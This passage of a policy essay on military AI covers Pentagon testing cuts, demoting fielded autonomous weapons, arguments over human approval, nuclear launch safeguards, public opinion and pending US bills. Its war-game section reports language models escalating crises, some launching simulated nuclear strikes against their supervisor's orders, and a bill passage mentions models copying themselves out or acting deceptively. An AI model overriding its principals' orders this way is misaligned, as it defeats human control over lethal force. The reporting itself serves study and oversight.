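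According to audit figures in a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. A defence official had told DefenseScoop that the office employed 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the cut, so some of the 126 posts were probably vacant. On the official's numbers, the office went from about 2.8 programmes per person to 3.8, even after it shortened its list of programmes. Staff shortages may not fully explain why programmes were removed, since GAO mentions several factors.

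Fast-track programmes get the least attention. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of them. By February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. The audit also raised the concern that the services might use the fast track to avoid operational testing.

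The audit's warning that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults rests largely on what the office's staff told the auditors. They said they had more programmes to oversee, some outside their expertise. They also lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months. The staff have an interest in defending their office, but they are well placed to know which checks they no longer have time for. The services must still test autonomous weapons whether or not the office oversees them, so the cuts remove an independent check but leave the tests in place.

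The results have also become harder for outsiders to follow. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the office removed its public reports from its website. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising weapons testing, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven. According to the letter, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

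### Wartime pressure and the cost of delay

War and competition tend to push militaries to give systems more authority. If an enemy's drones attack without waiting for approval, pausing for approval looks like a weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that authority is hard to take back, because programmes gain supporters, units come to depend on them and doctrine adapts to what the weapons can do. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, the Pentagon openly chose speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

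Slow approval does lead to deaths, however, and the case for speeding it up is strongest in defence against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes a September order telling officials to treat delays to counter-drone requests as operational risks. The order would also cut the time needed to clear tested software for military networks from months to days or weeks, and give safety reviewers a shared library of hazard assessments so they don't repeat each other's work. These are sensible ways to save time, because waiting three months for a signature does not make a weapon safer.

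More testing is worth the delay if it is expected to save more lives than fielding the system sooner would. In an invented example, a new defence would save two lives a month, so three more months of tests would mean six deaths it could have prevented. If there is a 10% chance that the tests would reveal a fault that would otherwise bring down an aircraft with 80 people on board, they save eight lives on average and are worth the delay. At 5%, they save only four and are not worth it. Early fielding will often be right for an interceptor that can only reach small drones near a base, because its worst accident is much smaller, but seldom for a weapon that searches for vehicles in a populated area. Rushing a weapon into service can also get the soldiers who rely on it killed, as happened with the M16.

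The November memo requires officials to report each delay or denial to a counter-drone task force, but as Vincent describes it, there is no matching duty to report harm from premature approvals. Recording both would remove the bias towards approval with little extra work.

Wood and Hamilton propose reducing the conflict by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, at the companies' discretion, so that review runs alongside development. Engineers can easily fix a problem found in the first version, but one found at the end may force them to rework everything built on top of it. Advisers who spend years with a design team may become attached to its product, so someone else should still make the final decision.

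### When a system should lose authority

Demotion gets much less attention than promotion. The Directive requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the approval no longer covers it. It also requires monitoring for changes that call for more testing, but it doesn't specify how much authority a fielded weapon keeps during that testing. A force could decide this in advance with triggers such as these.

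| Trigger | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A new software version or another supplier's model | People approve each target until the new version passes its tests |
| A move to new terrain | The system only advises until the force has local test results |
| Evidence that the enemy can fool the system | Every unit with the same software returns to human approval |
| A strike on something nobody selected | Suspension until investigators find the cause |
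| Reviewers who miss known errors planted in exercises | Fewer recommendations per reviewer and more time for each |

Software that only advises also needs triggers for review. The Cove article proposes a new legal review whenever a developer updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. Until that review is done, staff would flag recommendations from the recently updated model. The flag would change the paperwork and prompt a later review but would not stop the strike, so it is a much weaker measure than demoting the system.

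One failure may be weak statistical evidence that a weapon is less reliable than believed. If a weapon's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in its first 1,000 uses is about 10%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. Suspending an offensive weapon after its first wrong strike still makes sense, because a needless pause means missing some targets, while pausing too late may lead to deaths. For missile defence, where a pause also endangers the crew, a narrower restriction is often better, such as requiring approval only for objects that could be aircraft.

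Reducing a system's authority should require less seniority than increasing it. A commander who sees a drone chasing the wrong lorries should be able to ground every drone of that type in the unit at once, and only the officials who approved the weapon should be able to restore its authority.

When a system is demoted, people must also be able to take over its work. Parasuraman and colleagues listed loss of skill among the drawbacks of automation, and a crew that has not chosen its own targets for a year may do so badly when the software is withdrawn. The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 shows another danger. A single order undid the restriction that commanders had imposed after the first shootdown. Forces therefore have to rehearse the return to human control as carefully as they test the software.

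## Where human decision is argued to be required without exception

Many governments, campaigners and scholars think people should keep some decisions however good the software becomes, even if a military adjusts the human role in other decisions according to evidence about each system. They have proposed fixed rules for four cases: the launch of nuclear weapons, attacks aimed at people, weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and any lethal attack that no person has approved.

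### Who would draw each line

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised human control of nuclear launch in some form, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

One of two other bans that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed since 2021 would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. A force may not attack a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded, and that is hard for a machine to detect, whereas a tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing. The ban would have the odd result of protecting a soldier walking beside a tank but not the crew inside it.

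The ICRC's other ban would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This is closer to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. But "predict" is ambiguous, because the user of a drone that attacks any enemy radar may know what kind of thing it will hit but not where or when. The ICRC would regulate the remaining autonomous weapons by limiting their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use.

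Campaigners also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as part of a new law ensuring human control over force. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that many governments want the subject discussed, but voting for a resolution doesn't commit a state to any of these bans. China has called some autonomous weapons unacceptable, but it defines them so narrowly that few if any existing weapons would qualify. Its definition requires, for example, that the weapon be impossible to stop once activated.

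The broadest position is that every lethal attack should require human approval. Annett and Giordano come close to this position, and Pakistan has long called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind signed a 2018 pledge that the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine. Anthropic's position is more conditional. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

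Applied to particular systems, the three lines on conventional weapons give different answers.

| System | No autonomous attacks aimed at people | No unpredictable effects | No lethal attack without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles by itself | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if the target has nobody aboard |
| Drone that searches a large area for radars | Permitted, though radar crews may die | Doubtful | Banned |
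| Sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a fence | Banned | Possibly permitted if it works reliably | Banned |
| Software that nominates people, with an officer approving each in 20 seconds | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The software in the last row crosses none of the lines, because a person formally approves every attack. A stricter reading could require informed approval, but then whether the line was crossed would no longer be a simple yes-or-no question.

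### Legal judgment and answerability

The legal argument for human approval runs as follows:

1. Every attack must satisfy the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.
2. Whether it does depends on facts and values that nobody can fully write down in advance.
3. Only a person can weigh them.
4. Therefore a person must decide on each attack.

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, gives the example of a child crouched by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He doubts that more data or computing power will let software tell which it is.

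Critics answer that the law doesn't specify when the judgment must take place. The First Additional Protocol addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a commander who sends a weapon into an empty stretch of sea may already have made the required judgment. Ramos himself accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The claim that only people can weigh such matters has also weakened, since AI models can now discuss proportionality in detail, though their answers are hard to check.

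Defenders of the argument can correctly reply that a judgment made before launch soon goes out of date in a town. But this is a much stronger reason to require human approval for attacks in crowded streets than for all lethal attacks.

The best-known version of the argument about answerability is in a 2007 article by Robert Sparrow. He argues that killing in war is tolerable only if someone can answer for unlawful deaths. A machine can't, because punishing it would be pointless. Blaming its programmers or commander would be unfair if they could neither foresee nor control its choice of target. Nobody would then be answerable, so forces should not use such a weapon. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) makes a similar case and quotes an IBM training manual's line that a computer "can never be held accountable". When Ramos's platoon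 shot two of its own side, he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Nobody would be taking responsibility if software printed the same sentence.

The premise that blaming the commander would be unfair is weak. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town knows it may do something terrible there, even without knowing what, and the law can punish recklessness. States are also responsible for violations by their forces, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

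Sparrow's side has a good reply in the case of a weapon that passed every official test and then attacked a bus, because the commander was not reckless and compensation from the state doesn't make any person answer for the deaths. But human approval doesn't ensure that anyone answers either. Officers reportedly drew up the coordinates for the Minab strike themselves, and nine months later the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The argument gives a good reason to name a responsible commander before every launch, which is a weaker requirement than human approval of every shot.

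### Dignity and reliability

According to the dignity argument, anyone deciding to end a human life must at least be able to recognise its worth. A machine can't do this, because it only compares sensor data with a description of a target. Leaving the decision to a machine therefore treats the victim as an object, even if the victim is an enemy soldier and a lawful target. This objection applies however few mistakes machines make. Its supporters have included Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings who called in 2013 for a pause in developing autonomous weapons.

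Existing ways of killing in war present a difficulty for the argument that attacks by machines violate human dignity. Artillery crews fire at places they can't see, and a soldier may kill out of hatred without recognising the victim's worth. If those deaths violate dignity, the argument condemns much of modern warfare, and if they don't, it isn't obvious why a careful attack by a machine would.

Supporters reply that a person decided to fire the artillery at that place and could have decided not to, whereas an autonomous weapon leaves the last choice to a machine that cannot show mercy. This difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. A commander who sends a drone to search a small area for ten minutes has also partly decided who may die, and an officer who approves a named target in 20 seconds has hardly considered the person.

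Treating dignity as absolute can also mean accepting more civilian deaths. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill 20 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill ten. Someone who requires a human decision without exception has to accept the ten additional deaths. Some supporters would accept them because they think how people die matters as well as how many. Others may prefer to treat dignity as one strong reason among several, but then it no longer supports a requirement without exception.

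A more practical argument is about reliability. Forces should use a weapon only if it can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones well enough. Present systems can't do this in cluttered places or against an enemy who tries to fool them, and human approval would catch enough of their errors to be worth the delay. On this argument, people should approve each attack for now.

The experiments on automation bias count against the claim that people catch enough errors, and people also make errors themselves. The best reply is that different people make different mistakes, while drones running the same software share the same flaw and can repeat it until someone notices. That is a strong reason for caution with new systems. But each improvement in testing or accuracy weakens the reliability argument, while the dignity argument would hold just as well if the ten wrongful deaths fell to one. Anyone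 who relies on reliability alone, as Amodei appeared to do, should be able to name an error rate at which they would stop requiring a human decision.

### The case against fixed lines

Opponents of fixed lines begin with how people behave in combat. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for two decades that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target, and it doesn't seek revenge. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half of each group agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Zampaglione and colleagues describe how even drone crews far from the fighting suffer fatigue and distress that slow their reactions and lead to errors.

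If machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a rule against using them would lead to more civilian deaths. No public evidence yet shows that they would in ground combat, and Arkin's argument is mostly about what engineers could build. Soldiers can also refuse to go along with atrocities. At My Lai in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and Vietnamese villagers and threatened to have his crew fire on the Americans if they went on killing. A weapon that reliably follows orders would prevent some crimes of passion but make criminal orders easier to carry out.

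Opponents also argue that human approval is sometimes impossible. Most rules requiring approval permit missile defence without it, so the objection applies mainly to a drone that has lost contact with its operator and still has to search for a target. Requiring approval then amounts to banning the mission. Commanders might call off the attack, send a crewed aircraft, or fire less accurate weapons at the whole area. Only the last is clearly worse for civilians, so the rule's effect on them depends on what commanders would do instead.

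The remaining objection is that an enemy may not show the same restraint. A state that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't, and neither could easily check what the other was doing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this difficulty with checks under nuclear treaties. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one. No such instrument exists for AI, and whether a drone waits for approval may depend on a software setting. The states whose restraint would matter most are also reluctant, as the United States and Russia showed at November's review conference.

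Some limits don't depend on reciprocity. An army may not attack civilians even if its enemy does. But states can abandon a ban when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the danger from Russia, which never joined it. An absolute ban is therefore more likely to last where breaking it brings little military advantage.

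### Nuclear launch and the Petrov alarm

The case for always requiring a human decision is strongest for nuclear launch, because one mistake could kill millions of people and a state can often wait safely.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He thought a first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. He reported a false alarm before ground radar could show whether missiles were coming, and later said he had been only about 50% sure. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

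Petrov's job was to assess a warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. A promise of human control that covers only the launch decision would let software do his job. The episode shows that a person can use knowledge that isn't in the sensor data, but it doesn't show that people reliably do. Another officer might have passed the alarm on, though Soviet leaders might still not have launched.

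A simple calculation with invented figures supports his scepticism. Suppose a system never misses a real attack, gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of an attack is normally 1 in 1,000 a year. Over 1,000 years it would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so about 99% of its warnings would be false. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack within the next month to 1 in 10, a warning during that month would be more than 90% likely to be true. Because the likelihood that the same warning is true depends so heavily on the political situation, software would need a good estimate of the political danger to interpret it correctly.

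There is little time to make that estimate. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. Detection, checks and sending the orders take up some of that time, so by common estimates a US president would have under ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the warheads land.

But the president doesn't have to decide by then, because the United States could still retaliate from submarines hours after an attack. A ship's crew doesn't have that option, since it loses the ship if it waits too long. States with fewer weapons that could survive a first strike have less freedom to wait. The main reason to hurry is to avoid losing land-based missiles, and a state can reduce that pressure by relying on submarines instead of faster software.

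Some strategists see an advantage in automatic retaliation. According to published accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system could send launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership, though a crew in a bunker still took part in the decision. If leaders trust such a system, they have less reason to launch early on a doubtful warning. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it leaves people less control over whether to carry it out. Having less control would also make it harder to stop a launch after a false alarm.

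### What nuclear states have promised

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it isn't binding and covers only the decision. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a broader commitment by France and Britain to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" could include judging whether a missile warning is real, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

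A 2024 White House framework prohibited US agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) objects that such phrases set no minimum for what the human must do. An officer who reads out a computer's conclusion is in the loop, and so is one who spends five minutes checking the raw data. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" when forces carry out a president's nuclear decision. That protects against automatic launch but leaves much open about the advice that precedes the decision. According to Arms Control Today, a Senate committee's draft bill would add a categorical ban on using AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.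 The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 goes further than most of these promises. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will ensure it. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. A broader resolution on military AI had met much less opposition in committee, passing by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

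The nuclear powers' objections concern how far human control should extend and who gets to decide, so their votes don't mean they want machines to launch missiles. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first.

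At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### When AI supplies the warning or the targets

A president who alone can order a launch may still depend on software for nearly everything known about the attack. If AI had combined the satellite signals in 1983 into the message "attack confirmed, high confidence", Petrov would have had less reason to doubt it. RSIS warns that developers have little data for training or testing such systems, and that an enemy could corrupt that data. Nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely heavily on simulations, test launches and false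 alarms.

The Western objection to the UN resolution has some merit, because better software might recognise reflected sunlight and prevent a false alarm. A state could get this benefit by letting AI flag a warning as doubtful but never confirm one by itself. Confirmation would require people to check a separate type of sensor. The software could still wrongly dismiss a real attack, but that risk is more tolerable for a state whose submarines can retaliate later.

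AI could also influence the choice of targets, because a president would never see attack options that the software had left out. Human launch authority is therefore too weak a safeguard on its own. People also need access to the underlying evidence, a way to ask for other options, and permission to wait.

### Language models in nuclear war games

Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five language models tested in imagined crises tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 study, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't remove the problem.

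In Payne's 2026 experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident turned a less extreme choice into a full attack. The accidents may be the most realistic part of the experiment, since a leader already close to all-out war has little room for a misunderstanding or a technical fault.

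Payne's results are worrying for anyone who wants fast advice in a nuclear crisis, but they don't measure how likely a model is to recommend a real strike, because the models were playing to win a game. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change in the models' behavior.

Jensen and colleagues ran a less dramatic test that collected many more answers. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Random guessing would have given 40%, because two of the five options were nuclear. Most of the nuclear choices were threats.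 GLM, the Chinese model with the highest rate, chose a threat in 22% of its answers and use in only about 1%.

The inconsistency is more troubling than the average. The five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, so an officer who asked twice could get different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could reflect a reasonable assessment of North Korea's situation or a bias in the training data, and the test can't show which because it has no correct answers.

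*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in another language can make models more restrained. In Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English. If the choice of language can change the advice this much, a model's recommendation is a poor basis for a nuclear decision, even when a person has the final say.

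Developers have since replaced many of these models, and newer ones may behave differently. Human advisers are imperfect too, so comparing models with people is more useful than measuring escalation rates alone. A government choosing an adviser needs to know whether the software does better or worse than its staff. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive.

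### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The survey covered China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and in how much the software did by itself.

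People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support was highest for identifying possible targets for air strikes and lower for suggesting attacks during combat. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular of all six uses in every country. Even so, its average score fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

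The survey question described a "defense system", which respondents probably found more acceptable than a drone that hunts for people. The survey therefore can't show how much support autonomous attacks would have. It also left out countries such as Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have much more direct experience of war.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who objected in principle were less likely to support the autonomous lethal system, but objecting was almost unrelated to average support across all six uses. A belief that AI benefits society predicted support much better, even for the autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, possibly because they feared that other countries would develop it first. Many people thus seem uneasy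 about machines that kill by themselves but do not object to software that helps a person choose whom to kill.

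## Lines written into law, policy and contracts

No American statute bans weapons that choose and attack people by themselves, although the law of war limits their use. The main US limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the executive branch can rewrite, and in contracts with AI companies, which it can decline to sign. Several members of Congress want to legislate limits, and diplomats have discussed a treaty since 2014.

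### "Any lawful use"

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. A company that accepts this wording can't forbid a military use that the law allows.

The policy restricts sellers rather than armed forces. In practice it mostly concerns the advisory tier, because the military uses commercial language models mainly to sort intelligence and draft plans. Contracting officers can enforce it by refusing to sign contracts that don't comply with it.

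Unlawful uses remain forbidden, but the law forbids less than policy does. The Directive is policy, so a use that breaches it is not necessarily unlawful. Congress has not banned autonomous weapons, so a company cannot rely on the word "lawful" alone to keep its model out of them.

### The order to rewrite the Directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review the policy every year. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements.

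The memorandum's stated aims leave open what the new Directive should contain. One aim, which Senator Ruben Gallego quoted in a letter to Hegseth, is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Another, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, is to adopt AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". The second aim could mean that commanders must stay in charge of autonomous weapons, or that neither the software nor its maker may obstruct an order, which was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

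The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised text had become public by early December. Congress's defence committees may know more, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief them within 30 days of any change to the Directive and explain the reasons.

Gallego (2026) worries most about haste. He asked how the new Directive would prevent friendly fire, both by weapons and through target recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 text does not cover. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, in the hope that the host government would close the bases. Closing the bases would help the enemy more than shooting the weapon down would.

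NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 Directive does not require this. If the rewrite of the Directive made it a rule, US policy would become much stricter than it is.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he is less concerned about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect safeguards against weapons that miss or attack their own side, but a weaker reason to expect safeguards for civilians, since a unit can win a battle with a weapon that sometimes kills them. Horowitz does think Congress could usefully write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

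### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October.

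A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. But according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation. The Pentagon could therefore start much of the work without a vote.

The command could greatly influence the limited-control tier, although it would not itself change what a weapon may do and the Directive would still apply. Some drones count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine requires crews to choose each target, and according to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's version of the command would be responsible for developing doctrine. The passage Vincent quotes from the mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and it doesn't mention human judgment. An organisation that leaders judge by how many drones it fields has a reason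 to write permissive doctrine, so it would be safer for someone outside the command to approve changes in what crews must decide.

### What Congress has already enacted

Most of the enacted rules require the Pentagon to report to Congress or write standards, and do not forbid particular weapons. Besides the notices about waivers and changes to the Directive, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 created two bodies that matter for oversight.

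The **AI Futures Steering Committee** must report by 31 January 2027 on how the Pentagon should govern advanced AI, including guardrails that keep people making appropriate decisions. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April, but at the end of June no public document showed that it had done so.

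The other body, a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, must write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess the major systems by January 2028. This law covers the advisory tier, which the Directive mostly does not. But a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. A targeting tool with 400 specialist users could therefore fall outside the requirement, even though it might influence more strikes than an office assistant with a million users.

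NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to speed up purchases of the newest models from several companies. That deadline fell in early October 2026, eight months before the assessment standard is due.

### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June 2026, would go much further. Its AI provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

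The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and list features that weapons must have. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its actions. The system must have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, give them adequate data for monitoring, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. The list gives the phrase some meaning, but nearly all of its items concern the machine. It doesn't specify how much an officer must know about a target or how long the officer must have to consider it. A system with a reliable stop button and complete records could comply even if its operator approved a target every 20 seconds.

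The manual fallback is also hard to apply to the weapons that forces most want to make autonomous. People can take over a gun on a crewed ship, but they can't take over a drone that has lost its link. A strict reading of the rule might keep such drones from searching for targets while out of contact, though a looser one might require only that manual control work whenever the link does.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to show that weapons work in realistic conditions and against an enemy that adapts. This is the draft's main independent check, but the office has already lost most of its authorised civilian posts. Arms Control Today adds that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than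 accidents and can reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

Other sections of the committee's text, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), cover sourcing requirements for AI outputs and AI's effect on soldiers' skills. Both are sensible to include, because a reviewer can hardly check an output without being able to trace its source, and may not notice errors after losing practice.

Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft doesn't address the waivers that the Directive allows for urgent military need. A directive can't override a statute, so the Pentagon could lose the power to waive anything that the new law required. Pentagon lawyers would probably argue that Congress would have mentioned such a large change.

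### How the rival bills differ

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using an autonomous weapon unless it falls under a listed exception. The exceptions include three of the Directive's four exemptions from senior review, and the bill adds one for intercepting surface-to-air missiles. It omits the Directive's exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

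For any other autonomous weapon, the defence secretary would have to ask Congress for approval and explain why a weapon under closer human control couldn't do the job. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. To speed up the process, the bill would limit committee review to 20 days and Senate debate to ten hours.

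| System | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee draft | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship against missiles | Permitted without senior review | Permitted with manual fallback and records | Permitted once the defence secretary certifies it |
| The same gun on an uncrewed ship sailing alone | Permitted without senior review | Probably permitted on the same terms | Banned unless Congress approves it |
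| Drone that searches a box for missile launchers | Permitted after senior review | Permitted after review, if people can intervene | Banned unless Congress approves it |
| Software that nominates targets for an officer | Not covered | Permitted with appropriate human judgment | Permitted after senior approval |

The bill's biggest addition to the advisory tier, shown in the last row, is a requirement for written approval of software that fuses intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. The approving official would have to be at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. An accountable person would also need the "practical ability" to stop using the software and, where technically feasible, access to the information behind its recommendations. These requirements would bring the rules for targeting software closer to those for weapons.

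But the Pentagon would have to notify Congress only when it first deployed a *category* of such software. If it later switched models, it might not have to notify Congress again, even though a new model can behave quite differently.

The bill also has drafting problems. It lists semi-autonomous weapons as an exception to a ban that doesn't cover them, then requires the secretary to certify every system on the list. Read literally, the bill would require certification even for ordinary homing missiles. It also copies the Directive's phrase about weapons with no mode in which they are "intended" to act autonomously, so it has the same gap for drones that could choose targets but whose manuals describe no such use.

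The committee's ban on AI nuclear launch decisions and Gillibrand's ban on AI nuclear targeting leave different gaps. Gillibrand's bill would also keep AI from carrying out a launch, but it doesn't clearly cover software that advises a president whether to launch. A law combining both texts would cover more than either does, but it would still allow AI to assess the warning of an attack.

Gillibrand's bill would also impose duties on AI companies. A supplier of the most powerful models would have 72 hours to report a theft of its model or an attempt by the model to copy itself to an outside system, and seven days to report newly found deceptive behaviour or unauthorised autonomous action. The Pentagon has good reason to want to know about such faults because they could affect every unit that uses the model.

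Senator Elissa Slotkin's narrower AI Guardrails Act would require human authorisation for lethal force by autonomous weapons, keep AI from launching nuclear weapons and restrict AI surveillance of Americans. It is easier to understand than Gillibrand's bill but does little about software that only recommends targets. Senator Mark Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on another bill, and the Senate committee put substantial portions of it into its draft. Senator Schiff's HALO Act focuses on design limits and records for individual weapons. The Democratic senators' other bills are all more specific than the committee's draft about protecting Americans from surveillance.

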